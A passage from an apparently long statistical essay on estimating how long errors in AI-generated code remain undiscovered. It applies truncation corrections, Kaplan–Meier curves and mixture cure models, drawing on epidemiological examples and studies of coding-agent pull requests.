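The two curves differ by at most 2.5 percentage points over the first year, too little to distinguish them reliably with a few hundred errors. Yet one implies that 2 per cent of errors are still hidden after two years, and the other implies 23 per cent. A good fit over the first year is therefore no evidence of how many errors stay hidden for longer.

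Seaman and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated the time from first symptoms to death using Public Health England's records of 304 people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. In the sample, 2 per cent had lived more than 30 days after their symptoms began. After correction, the estimated share ranged from 21 to 88 per cent, depending on which distribution and likelihood they used. The gamma and lognormal curves looked much more alike over the first 31 days than after that.

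If the discovery hazard for one kind of error is always the same multiple of the hazard for another, comparing the two kinds is mathematically enough to estimate F(x*). But the estimate depends entirely on that assumption, and Seaman and colleagues report that even the inventors of one such method discouraged using it for this purpose.

### AIDS after blood transfusions

Statisticians developed much of this theory in the 1980s to estimate how long HIV infection takes to become AIDS. Most patients did not know when they had caught the virus, but doctors could look up the date for those infected by a blood transfusion. Lagakos and his co-authors noted that nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected, because an infection came to light only when it led to AIDS. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, had already recognised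 that the observation period might be too short. Lui, Peterman and colleagues (1988), writing later about 37 children with AIDS, called the plain average misleading and fitted a truncated Weibull distribution instead.

Estimates of the incubation period of AIDS varied widely. By the time Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987) published *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, one analysis had put the mean at 4.5 years and a rougher one, which assumed a normal distribution, had put it at 15. Their own estimate was 8.2 years for adults and 2.0 for children under five. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference based on retrospective ascertainment*, developed parametric and nonparametric methods for the American transfusion data. The nonparametric analysis showed that the data could not determine the total number infected or the percentiles of the incubation period.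 European records had the same weakness. In *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991), the median for adults ranged from 6.5 to 11 years, depending on whether the analysis used a Weibull or a gamma distribution and whether it included diagnoses up to 1987 or 1988.

Better evidence came from people whose infections were not discovered through an AIDS diagnosis. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) combined extensive information about when gay men in the city had become infected with the dates of diagnoses. It estimated a median of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than earlier estimates. *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS* (1988) studied 84 men with roughly known infection dates and gave a mean of 7.8 years, though its 90 per cent interval ran from 4.2 to 15 years. Cooley, Myers and Hamill (1996), in *A meta-analysis of estimates of the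 AIDS incubation distribution*, pooled 12 studies and put the median at about 10 years, but the standard distributions still implied very different hazards beyond the median.

So Medley and colleagues had come fairly close using truncated data. The transfusion records alone gave little reason to prefer an estimate of 8 years to one of 4.5 or 15. The equivalent for errors would be a sample of old work that people recheck from scratch, whether or not anyone has complained about it.

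### Using the growth rate

The San Francisco estimate worked because the researchers knew roughly how many infections had occurred at each date. Knowing how many errors occurred at each date would help in the same way. Seaman and colleagues give a small example that also applies to errors. Suppose that errors take either no time or one month to find, and that at the end of February the list has ten of each kind from January and none from February. It is still too early to have found any slow errors from February. The conditional likelihood gives an estimate of one half for the share of quick errors, because only January's errors are on the list. If an analyst knows that as many errors occurred in February as in January, the absence of quick errors from February suggests that the true share is lower.

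An analyst can use that information by modelling growth and estimating the origin dates and latencies together. In calculations with exponential growth and gamma-distributed delays, Seaman and colleagues found that the conditional likelihood could waste up to a third of the sample compared with a joint model that estimates the growth rate, and up to 42 per cent compared with one in which the rate is known. The joint model's gain comes entirely from assuming a shape for growth. If the analyst places no restriction on the number of errors at each date, the joint model and the conditional likelihood give the same answer.

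The assumption can also do harm, because a modest error in the growth rate can nearly double the estimated delay. For the COVID-19 deaths, the gamma model gave a mean delay of 19 days under the conditional likelihood, but 36 days when growth was fixed at 0.14 a day, a published estimate from early in the epidemic. The growth rate estimated from the British data was 0.11 a day, and the curves that used 0.14 fitted those data considerably worse. Counts of AI-written commits are less reliable than that estimate, and the growth of errors is less certain still, so for errors the conditional likelihood looks like the safer choice despite the waste.

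### How well the corrections work

Correction works well when delays are short compared with the history on record, and it can change the estimate substantially. Charniga and colleagues cite an early estimate of COVID-19's incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. This raised the estimated length of quarantine needed to catch 99 per cent of cases from 10 days to 14.

Several of the same epidemiologists had earlier tested the available methods on simulated outbreaks, where they knew the true delays. They drew delays from three lognormal distributions, with means of 3.6, 5.9 and 8.3 days, and let infections grow or shrink at constant rates of up to 0.2 a day. They ran each simulation 20 times, using 200 cases observed by day 30 with dates rounded to whole days. They also simulated complete epidemic waves and tested the methods on the data available at 15, 30, 45 and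 60 days, with samples of 10 to 400 cases.

Methods that ignored truncation underestimated the mean by up to half. Those that handled both truncation and rounded dates generally recovered it. Overall, the team recommended a version of the conditional likelihood that treats the exact dates as unknowns, though a simpler approximation did only slightly worse. When growth was fast, a method with no corrections beat some that corrected only one of the two problems, because its two biases partly cancelled.

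When growth was fast and delays were long, even the recommended method could not estimate the mean or the spread precisely. Its estimates could be too high or too low, although its intervals still contained the true mean. In the hardest case, with growth of 0.2 a day and a mean delay of 8.3 days, the growth rate times the mean delay is about 1.7. If errors in AI-written code take a year to find on average and their number grows as fast as that of the marked commits on GitHub, the same product is about 3.0. Data on those errors would be more heavily truncated than any in the simulations, so a correction that properly reflects the uncertainty would probably give a very wide interval.

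The team then estimated the time from first symptoms to a test in the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. For each of four 60-day windows, they compared what an analyst could have estimated at the end of the window with an estimate from the complete records. The recommended methods came close in every window, but the test was an easy one. In the period of fastest growth, the truncated records already included 3,149 of 3,532 cases, and truncation shortened the average delay by only about half a day. The delay itself changed more than that during the epidemic, rising from about five days to seven and then falling again.

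One shortcut is to drop recent cases and average the rest. The team tested a version of this in the simulations by dropping the last ten days. It did better than the other poor performers but considerably worse than the recommended methods. If the true mean latency is 12 months and the amount of work doubles every four months, dropping all errors less than a year old would discard 71 per cent of the list. The remaining list would still be missing a quarter of the older errors.

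### When the origin date is uncertain

Truncation makes a vague origin date harder to handle, because the date determines both the latency and the limit. Suppose an error was made in June and found on 15 August, and an analyst reads the record on 30 September. If the origin was 1 June, the latency is 75 days and the limit is 121. If it was 30 June, the latency is 46 days and the limit is 92. The recommended method treats the origin as unknown and considers every date in June, each with its own latency and limit. This matters most for recent errors. If the record gives the origin only as "September", an analyst who assumes the last day of the month gets a limit of zero and has to divide by zero.

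The method also needs a probability for each possible date, and these are usually set equal. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025) does this for infections whose start and end are both uncertain. It calculates the chance that the infection would end within the recorded interval for each possible starting day, then adds up these chances. When the number of errors is growing, later dates are more likely. This matters little if the record gives the month, but a great deal if it gives only the year. If errors double every 2.8 months, 82 per cent of a year's errors occur in its second half, and equal probabilities would make the estimated latencies far too long.

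Analysts no longer have to program these corrections themselves. epiforecasts' *Understanding delay distributions in EpiNow2*, part of the manual for an epidemiological software package, points to a function that fits a delay distribution while allowing for both truncation and interval-censored dates.

### When latency depends on the origin date

All of these methods assume that errors made at different times have the same distribution of latencies, an assumption that fails easily. In the Ebola data, delays lengthened as cases mounted, possibly because testing could not keep up. The European AIDS estimates may have shifted between 1987 and 1988 because more patients were getting treatment that postponed the disease. A new test suite or a better reviewing model could likewise shorten the latency of errors from the day it is introduced.

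An analyst can test part of the assumption by splitting the list by origin date and comparing the reverse-time hazards of older and newer errors over the latencies observable in both groups. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, turn that comparison into a regression, which allows formal tests.

Such a test misses some changes. Suppose that reviewers used to find 10 per cent of errors in the first month, 6 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third. With better tools they find 20, 12 and 8 per cent. They now catch twice as many errors within three months, but in both periods 50 per cent of the errors caught in that time surface in the first month, 30 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. The reverse-time hazards over those months are therefore identical, and the test finds no change.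 The list of found errors gets longer, but it would grow in the same way if reviewers had not improved and the agents had made twice as many errors.

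## Following every piece of work, with or without a known error

A list of found errors can get longer because reviewers have improved, because agents make more errors, or because there is more work. An analyst can separate out the effect of more work by using the right-censored record, which has a row for every piece of work, or item, from the day someone finishes it.

The extra rows also remove the bias from growth. In the earlier example, a company's work doubles every four months and its errors take 12 months to find on average, but the errors found so far took only 3.9 months on average. If every item contains one error, people have found 325 errors per thousand items, over a total of 3,900 months of follow-up. That is one discovery per 12 months of follow-up, which is the true rate.

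### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Dividing discoveries by follow-up time works only if the discovery hazard is constant. Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), described an estimator that needs no such assumption. Let K(t) be the share of items in which nobody has found an error by age t. At each age t_j when errors surface, let n_j be the number of items still under follow-up and d_j the number in which an error surfaces. Then

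K(t) = ∏ (1 − d_j / n_j) over all ages t_j up to t.

Suppose an analyst follows ten items. Errors surface in four of them, at months 1, 3, 3 and 7. Follow-up of the other six ends at months 2, 5, 5, 8, 8 and 8 with no error found.

| Age, months | Items under follow-up | Errors found | Factor | K(t) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.675 | 0.29 to 0.88 |
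| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.506 | 0.14 to 0.79 |

An item counts in n_j only at ages it reached during follow-up. The item that leaves at month 2 helps to estimate only the first factor. By month 8, people have found an error in an estimated 49 per cent of items.

The raw share is four in ten, or 40 per cent. This is too low because it treats the three items that left by month 5 as if they had stayed free of known errors until month 8. Dropping those three gives four in seven, or 57 per cent, which is too high because an equally young item would have stayed in the count if an error had surfaced in it.

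Using only items finished at least eight months ago is cautious and legitimate, but it discards three quarters of the items if the amount of work doubles every four months. Kaplan and Meier show how the newer items can improve the estimate. In their example, 100 items are tested for two years, and 30 survive the first year and 15 the second. Another 1,000 items are tested for one year, and 250 survive it. The first group alone gives a two-year survival rate of 15 per cent. Combining the groups gives a better estimate of first-year survival, 280 out of 1,100. Multiplying that by 15/30, the first group's survival rate in the second year, gives a two-year rate of 12.7 per cent. Ignoring the 250 survivors while counting the 750 failures would give 1.8 per cent.

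The method assumes that items whose follow-up ends early would have fared like other items of the same age. Kaplan and Meier warn that a change in surgical technique five years before a study would break this assumption, since only recent patients would benefit. A company that switched to a better coding agent six months ago has the same problem, because everything its curve shows beyond month 6 comes from the old agent. Comparing cohorts at the ages they have in common can reveal such a change, but this requires completion dates as well as durations.

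The formula also can't correct for rows that someone has removed from the data. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023) drew Kaplan–Meier curves for publicly known software vulnerabilities, measuring time from the first public mention. They report a median of 34 days to a fix and a 20 per cent chance that a vulnerability is still open after 150 days. However, they kept only fixes made within a year, which left 62,800 of 97,700 project–vulnerability pairs. If all the excluded pairs took longer than a year to fix, 49 per cent were still open after 150 days and the median was close to 150 days.

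### The confidence interval, the median and the restricted mean

The intervals in the table start from Greenwood's formula for the variance, which the reference article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* gives as

K(t)² × Σ d_j / (n_j (n_j − d_j)).

At month 8 the variance is 0.506² × (1/90 + 2/48 + 1/12), or 0.035, so the standard error is 0.19. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.87. The article recommends calculating the interval on a transformed scale, which works better in small samples and gives the 0.14 to 0.79 in the table. The share of items with an error found by month 8 could therefore be from 21 to 86 per cent. The estimate from these ten items is about as precise as one from seven items all followed for the full eight months.

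The median is the first age at which K(t) is 0.5 or less. In this example the curve stops at 0.506, so there is no median. The interval for the median starts at month 1, where the lower limit first drops below 0.5, and has no upper end. More data might produce a median, but if fewer than half of all items contain an error, the curve will never reach 0.5.

The mean has a similar problem. It is the area under the whole curve, and after month 8 the curve could be anywhere between 0.506 and zero. The *restricted mean* is the area up to a chosen age, as Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it. For the ten items and a limit of eight months it is

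1 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.675 × 4 + 0.506 × 1 = 6.0 months.

So the average item goes six of its first eight months without a known error, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.3 to 7.7 months. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* uses a trial of patients with liver cirrhosis as its illustration. Doctors followed no patient for more than 13 years, so the mean survival time could not be estimated. But the 138 men on placebo lived for an estimated 4.7 of the first ten years on average.

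A restricted mean needs to be reported with its time limit, because a mean of six months describes very different work when the limit is eight months than when it is twelve. Analysts usually fix the limit in advance, but *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) reports that choosing it from the data is also valid under mild conditions.

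### Items that enter late

A company may start its record in March and add older work that still has no known error. Such an item must count only from the age at which it entered. Suppose two such items join the ten at age four months and stay until month 8 with no error found. They raise the number under follow-up at month 7 from four to six, so the last factor becomes 5/6 and K(8) becomes 0.56. If the analyst counted them from age zero, K(8) would be 0.61, and the estimated share with an error found by month 8 would fall from 44 to 39 per cent.

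The second calculation is wrong because neither item could have contributed a discovery at month 1 or 3, since the company would not have enrolled an item whose error had surfaced that early. Kaplan and Meier handle late entry by treating it as a negative loss. If the company also kept records of the early discoveries, it could enrol all its old work from the completion date and avoid the problem.

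When nearly all items enter follow-up late, few are observed at young ages, so the start of the curve is very uncertain. An analyst can instead start at a later age, such as three months, and estimate K(t)/K(3), the share of items with no known error at three months that still have none at age t.

### An item with no known error may still contain one

A patient who has not died is alive. An item in which nobody has found an error may be sound, or it may contain an error that nobody has found yet. If π is the share of items that contain an error, and F(t) is the share of errors discovered by age t, then

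K(t) = 1 − πF(t).

The curve therefore depends on both how many errors there are and how fast people find them. The ten items give πF(8) = 0.49, so π could be anywhere from 0.49 to 1.

| | Half of items contain an error | 70% contain an error | All contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found within 3 months | 65% | 46% | 33% |
| Errors found within 8 months | 99% | 71% | 49% |
| Median latency | 3 months | 7 months | more than 8 months |
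| Items with no known error at month 8 that contain one | 1% | 41% | 100% |

All three columns produce exactly the same curve, so a larger sample would not help choose between them. The restricted mean is ambiguous in the same way. The average error stayed hidden for six of the eight months if every item contains an error, but for four if half do.

Waiting longer helps only up to a point. If the curve flattens, people may have found all the errors, or the rest may be very hard to find. Kaplan and Meier consider a sample in which half the items fail within a day and the others still work after 1,000 days. They advise reporting a survival of 0.50 at 1,000 days, when the test ended, and claiming nothing beyond that.

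Rechecking some of the work would separate the two quantities. If reviewers examined a random sample of the items with no known error at month 8 and found errors in 41 per cent of them, the estimate of π would be about 0.7. The reviewers would have to be thorough, since any error they missed would make the estimate too low.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) has follow-up data of this kind for 4,505 pull requests by AI coding agents. Each had already been part of its project for 30 days, so the 30-day figures need no correction for censoring. A verified fix followed 4.5 per cent of them, half within the first week. If a fix marks a discovery, πF(30 days) is about 0.045. An exponential curve through the two points has a mean latency of 11 days and implies that 4.8 per cent of the pull requests contained an error. But the data would look the same if 45 per cent contained one and people had found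 a tenth of those errors. The share followed by a fix rises to 22.9 per cent under the study's looser category of candidate fixes.

### When a tool lists the errors

The ambiguity disappears if the analyst knows where all the errors are. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues came close to this for one class of errors in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026). They examined 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. For each commit, they ran static analysis, which checks code against a set of rules without executing it, on the files before and after the change. They attributed an issue to the AI if its warning appeared only after the change and on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the issue was still in the latest version of the project.

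Of the 464,900 issues they could trace, 105,364 were still there, or 22.7 per cent.

| Time since the commit | Issues traced | Still present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

Liu and colleagues checked each issue only once, so the table shows whether an issue had disappeared by its current age, but not when, and is not a Kaplan–Meier curve. Each row describes a different cohort at a single age. If all the cohorts had followed the same curve, the share would fall from each row to the next, but it rises twice. If issues disappeared independently, chance would move each share by less than a percentage point with this many issues. Therefore, either the cohorts differ, perhaps in their projects or types of issue, or large groups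 of issues disappeared together.

To fit a single falling curve, an analyst would have to average the rows that are out of order. This gives about 23 per cent of issues remaining up to six months and 20 per cent after that. On that curve, nearly four fifths of the issues disappear within months of the commit and hardly any disappear later.

That is surprisingly fast, given that *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed lines of code in 120 established projects and found that half lasted at least 1.3 years in their original form. Automatic checks probably catch many flagged issues early, but some of the difference may come from the method. Liu and colleagues included commits on side branches, and code on a branch that nobody merged would be missing from the latest version even if nobody had fixed it. When two of the authors checked 99 issues by hand, the label "surviving"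 or "not surviving" was right for 84.8 per cent. The reported precision and recall imply that the software had labelled 45 of the 99 as surviving, twice the share in the full dataset, so its accuracy on the rest may be different.

### Removal is not discovery

Even a perfect record of when each issue disappeared would not give its latency, because people can delete or rewrite code without noticing what was wrong with it. In one of Gurov's samples, about 54 per cent of lines had been deleted, rewritten or reformatted by the end of the data. Nearly half of those lines were removed along with their whole file or in a deletion of more than twenty lines from it. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites its file, and note that this may understate how long issues persist. Counting issues this way also makes discovery look more common than it is.

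Conversely, an issue that is still present may have been discovered long ago. Anyone who runs the same tool sees the warning, and a team may decide not to fix it. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, account for 89.3 per cent of the issues, and many of them are easy to tolerate.

The circumstances of a change can show whether someone had discovered an error. In Stirling-PDF, Claude left an unused variable in a file, and a maintainer removed it the next day in a commit titled "Fix TypeScript linting error", which is clearly a discovery. In Firecrawl, a maintainer took 42 days to fix an undefined variable that the agent Devin had introduced. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which follows merged code until someone changes it, states that a modification does not imply a defect. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) comes closer to measuring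 discovery by classifying the changes that end a line's life and analysing corrective ones separately.

Static analysis also misses many errors. It can flag an undefined variable, but usually not a misread request, the wrong formula or an action that nobody authorised. Liu and colleagues report 100 per cent recall for valid issues, but this follows from checking only issues that the tools had flagged. Errors that no tool flags probably stay hidden for longer. If there were one such error for every flagged issue, and 80 per cent of these unflagged errors were still present, the overall share still present would be 51 per cent instead of 22.7. The study is therefore good evidence about what happens to errors that tools can flag, but it provides little evidence about other errors.

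### Several errors in one item

So far, follow-up of an item has ended when its first error is found, just as *Who Finishes the Job?* counts only the first fix. But an item can contain several errors, and the first one found tends to have a short latency. If an item contains three errors with independent, exponentially distributed latencies averaging 12 months each, the first will be found after four months on average. The time to first discovery can therefore fall because items have become larger or worse, even if people find any given error no faster.

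An analyst can avoid this by continuing to follow each item after its first error and adding up d_j / n_j over all discoveries. The total estimates λF(t), the average number of errors found per item by age t, where λ is the average number of errors per item. Suppose the four items with errors stay under follow-up until month 8, and another error turns up in one of them at month 4. The total is then 1/10 + 2/9 + 1/9 + 1/7, or 0.58 errors per item. This total still combines the number of errors with the speed of discovery, but it includes errors found after an item's first. The first discovery may prompt a closer look at the item, and later discoveries would then reflect that closer look more than routine checking.

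A list like that of Liu and colleagues can give each error its own row, but the rows are far from independent. Their commits contain 1.6 issues on average. If the issues were scattered at random, about 80 per cent of commits would have at least one, but only 9.1 per cent do, and those average 17.5 each. Deleting one bad file may remove dozens of errors at the same time.

Greenwood's formula assumes that rows are independent, so its intervals are far too narrow for such data. Gurov found that, of the lines added by one commit that later disappear, two thirds disappear together in a single later commit. When he allowed for correlation between lines from the same project, the intervals for his estimated effects became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from only 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects.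 Whether one agent's code seemed to be changed sooner than human code depended on whether they allowed for this correlation. The number of projects is usually a better guide to the precision of such a curve than the number of errors.

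## Errors that may never be found

Items with no known error resemble cancer patients who are still well some years after treatment. Some patients will relapse and others never will, and for a long time nobody can tell which. In 1949 Boag proposed a model in which treatment permanently cures some patients and the survival times of the rest follow a lognormal distribution. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, believe this was the first model of its kind. Berkson and Gage took it up in 1952, and Farewell's 1982 version let patients' characteristics affect both the chance of cure and the survival times.

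Boag fitted his model to 121 women with breast cancer. The Kaplan–Meier curve for these women levels off at about 0.30, so roughly 30 per cent (95 per cent interval 19 to 48 per cent) appear to have been cured.

### The mixture cure model

The model is

S(t) = (1 − p) + p S_u(t).

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates S(t), the share of work items with no known error at age t. The share of items in which an error would eventually surface is p, and S_u(t) is the share of those errors still undiscovered at age t (u stands for "uncured"). As t grows, S_u(t) falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − p.

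The "cured" share, 1 − p, includes both sound items and items with an error that nobody will ever find. Suppose an error would eventually be found in 40 of 100 items. The other 60 may all be sound, or 30 may be sound and 30 may contain an error that is never found. The model gives p = 0.40 in both cases, but the share of errors never found is zero in the first and 43 per cent in the second. 1 − p equals the share of errors never found only when every item in the data is known to contain an error, as in a list of issues flagged by a tool.

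### More errors or slower discovery

Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, use *incidence* for whether an event can occur and *latency* for when it occurs, if it can. Each has its own regression, and the same characteristic can appear in both. The incidence regression is usually logistic, so the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), depend on characteristics such as which agent did the work. In the latency regression, each characteristic usually multiplies the discovery hazard by a constant. Medical researchers use this separation to distinguish treatments that cure from treatments that only prolong life, as in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*.

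Suppose a company replaces its coding agent, and latencies are exponential.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items in which an error would surface | 10% | 20% |
| Mean latency of those errors | 3 months | 6 months |
| Items with an error found by month 1 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Items with an error found by month 3 | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Items with an error found by month 24 | 10.0% | 19.6% |

At every age, people have found errors in more of the new agent's items. An analyst who compared only the hazards per item might conclude that the new agent's errors surface faster, even though they take twice as long. With enough follow-up, the cure model would show that the odds that an error will surface rise by a factor of 2.25 and that the discovery hazard of the errors that do surface halves.

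A higher p means more errors of the kind that get found. It would also rise if reviewers began to catch a type of error they had always missed, even if the agents made no more errors than before.

The two regressions can also interfere with each other. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) gives an example with two groups. In the first, half the subjects are cured. Two descriptions fit the second group equally well. Either two thirds are cured and the rest have twice the hazard of the first group's uncured subjects, or one third are cured and the rest have a hazard that starts out equal to that of the first group's uncured subjects and then falls towards zero. Standard software assumes that the hazards keep a constant ratio, so it always reports more cures in the second group than in the first, although the second description has fewer. In 1,000 data sets simulated from the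 second description, the software's average estimate of the effect on cure was in the wrong direction.

This example is weaker than it looks. In the second description, the hazard falls so fast that half of the supposedly uncured subjects never have the event. Together with the cured third, this means that two thirds of all subjects never have it, as in the first description. Putter and Andersen themselves note that p has its intended meaning only if S_u falls to zero. The problem is real if the hazard stays low until the study ends and rises later, because the data then cannot show which description is right.

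### What six months of data can show

We assume that every item contains exactly one error, so 1 − p is the share of errors that are never found. The table compares three possibilities. The third uses a Weibull distribution, whose hazard falls steadily with age when its shape parameter is below 1.

| Share of errors found by month | 3 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All surface, exponential with mean 60 months | 4.9% | 9.5% | 33% | 63% | 86% |
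| Half surface, exponential with mean 28.4 months | 5.0% | 9.5% | 29% | 44% | 49% |
| All surface, Weibull with shape 0.96 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 32% | 60% | 83% |

After six months, the first two rows differ only in the share of discoveries made in the first three months, which is 51.3 per cent in one row and 52.6 per cent in the other. An analyst would need counts from about 55,000 items for that difference to be twice its standard error. Even then, the analyst could not distinguish the second row from the third, in which every error is eventually found, because the two rows have the same counts.

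Farewell (1986), in *Mixture models in survival analysis*, recommended using the likelihood function to judge what such data can show. Suppose people follow 1,000 of these items and find 49 errors by month 3 and another 46 by month 6. If latencies are exponential, the likelihood when half the errors eventually surface is 98 per cent of the likelihood when all do. A 95 per cent interval for p runs from about 15 per cent to 100. Software would report a single best estimate of about 80 per cent, and a reader who saw only that number could easily conclude that a fifth of errors never surface.

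Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, distinguish two meanings of "identifiable" that explain how this can happen. In the first sense, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different curves when compared over all ages up to infinity. Cure models with the usual latency distributions, including the Weibull and the lognormal, meet this condition. In the second sense, a model is identifiable if data with a limited follow-up can determine its parameters, and six months of data on slow errors cannot determine them.

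### The plateau and sufficient follow-up

The share of errors that will eventually be found, p, may be small with quick discovery or large with slow discovery. These two cases can be told apart once nearly all of those errors have been found, because the share still undetected then levels off near 1 − p. A long plateau is therefore the main evidence that some errors will never be found.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with one arm of a leukaemia trial. Over more than seven years of follow-up, events become rarer after year four, and the last one comes more than a year before the end. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve steps down right to the end without reaching a plateau. They advise looking at the number of events per unit of time, not the size of the steps. Late steps are larger because fewer patients remain under follow-up, even if events are no more frequent.

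When a body of work is growing fast, few of its items are old, so the plateau is the part of the curve with the least data. If 20 items are followed for another six months and nobody finds an error in any of them, the true chance of finding an error in a given item during that time could still be as high as 14 per cent.

Follow-up is *sufficient*, in the strict sense that Maller and Zhou introduced in 1992, if the longest possible follow-up is at least as long as the longest possible latency among errors that surface at all. Otherwise an old item with no known error could belong to either group. Their test compares the flat end of the curve with the stretch just before it. Suppose there are 200 items, the longest follow-up is 24 months and the last discovery came at month 18. The flat end lasts six months, so the analyst counts the discoveries in the six months up to and including month 18.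 If there are N of them among n items, the test calculates

α = (1 − N/n)^n

and declares follow-up sufficient if α is below 0.05. With four discoveries α is 0.018, and with two it is 0.13. The reasoning is that if errors were still surfacing at the earlier pace, the last six months would probably not have been empty.

Because α is close to e^(−N), three discoveries in that window are always enough, whether there are 200 items or 200,000. This requirement is easy to meet, but the ten items used earlier to illustrate the Kaplan–Meier curve do not meet it. Their last discovery came at month 7 and follow-up ended at month 8, so the window is one month long. It contains one discovery, which gives an α of 0.35.

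Maller and Zhou noticed that the test could classify follow-up as sufficient too often, and published an alternative in 1996. But simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) showed that the alternative also had error rates well above the nominal level, especially with longer follow-up. Part of the problem is the strict definition of sufficient follow-up. An exponential distribution has no longest latency, so no follow-up could ever be sufficient for it, even if 99.9 per cent of errors had been found.

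Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, call follow-up "practically" sufficient if only a small share of the events that will ever happen, such as 1 per cent, are still to come. Their test assumes that events do not become more frequent again late in follow-up, and the analyst must choose an age after which an event is almost impossible. Suppose people have found errors in 40 per cent of items by month 24, and the analyst is confident that none will surface after month 60. If more than 1 per cent of the discoveries were still to come, all within the next 36 months, the rate at month 24 would be at least 0.01 × 0.40/36, or about 1.1 discoveries per 10,000 items per month. If the estimated rate is clearly below that, follow-up is practically sufficient.

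This is a better question than the strict one, but both conditions are hard to apply to errors. An audit can make discoveries more frequent again at any age, and an analyst who already knew the age after which errors are no longer found would have little need for the test. The 2026 journal version of *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* reports simulations in which the new test's error rate was generally closer to the nominal level than those of the older tests. All the tests did poorly when few subjects could have the event and censoring was heavy. Data on work items will often be like this. For example, few of the AI agents' pull requests described earlier led to a verified fix.

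The null hypothesis of the 2023 test is that follow-up is sufficient, so a small sample will tend to pass. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to presume that follow-up is insufficient when there is doubt, because wrongly assuming a plateau leads to wrong conclusions about the cured share. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that follow-up can be sufficient for the data as a whole but not for every group in it, so analysts who compare groups need to check each one.

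### How long to wait

After a failed test, an analyst still needs to know how much longer to wait. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, calculate this by fitting a cure model and finding the age at which S_u(t) falls to a chosen tolerance. For an exponential distribution and a tolerance of 1 per cent, that age is 4.6 times the mean. If half of all errors surface, with a mean latency of 28.4 months, the required age is 131 months, or almost eleven years. With the same mean and a Weibull shape of one half, which makes the hazard fall quickly with age, the required age is 25 years.

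Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a slightly less demanding method, RECeUS, by Selukar and Othus. The analyst first checks that a cure model fits better than models without a cured share. The estimated cured share must then exceed 2.5 per cent, and S_u(t)/S(t) must be below 0.05 at the end of follow-up. In the same exponential example, this ratio is 0.90 after six months and 0.22 after five years, and drops below 0.05 only after nearly nine years.

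Both calculations use an S_u fitted to the same data whose follow-up may be too short. Silva-Resende and colleagues note that short follow-up often makes the estimated cured share too high. The model then counts slow errors as ones that never surface, so it underestimates the latencies of the rest, and the recommended wait is too short.

### When a slow tail looks like a plateau

In Boag's data, the curve is flat from about 90 months except for one death at 120.6 months. An analyst who read it at month 115 would have seen a plateau. Harris and Hellman argue in *Observations on survival curve analysis with particular reference to breast cancer treatment* that identifying a cured group in breast cancer takes more than ten years of follow-up.

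Errors can have a similar tail. Suppose every item contains an error, half of the errors have a mean latency of two months, and the other half have a mean of 20 years. By the end of the first year, people have found almost all the quick errors and the curve is at 0.48. Over the second year it falls by only 2.4 points. If 20 items remain under follow-up throughout that year, there is about a one in three chance that none of their errors will surface and the curve will be flat. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that half the items are sound.

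Putter and Andersen produced false plateaus with far more data. They simulated 5,000 subjects, none of them cured, with a hazard that rises and falls periodically and is close to zero around times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, the curves levelled off at around 55 per cent, and the data passed Maller and Zhou's tests both for a cured group and for sufficient follow-up. When follow-up ended between times 6 and 7, the data passed both tests again, but the plateau was at 25 per cent.

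They concede that such a hazard may look contrived, but point to clinical trials in which doctors check for progression only at scheduled visits. It is quite realistic for errors. A company that audits its work every spring may find few errors in the autumn, and a record that ends then will show a plateau. A curve drawn just before the review that uncovered the Medicare breach could also have looked flat.

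### Whether to use cure models at all

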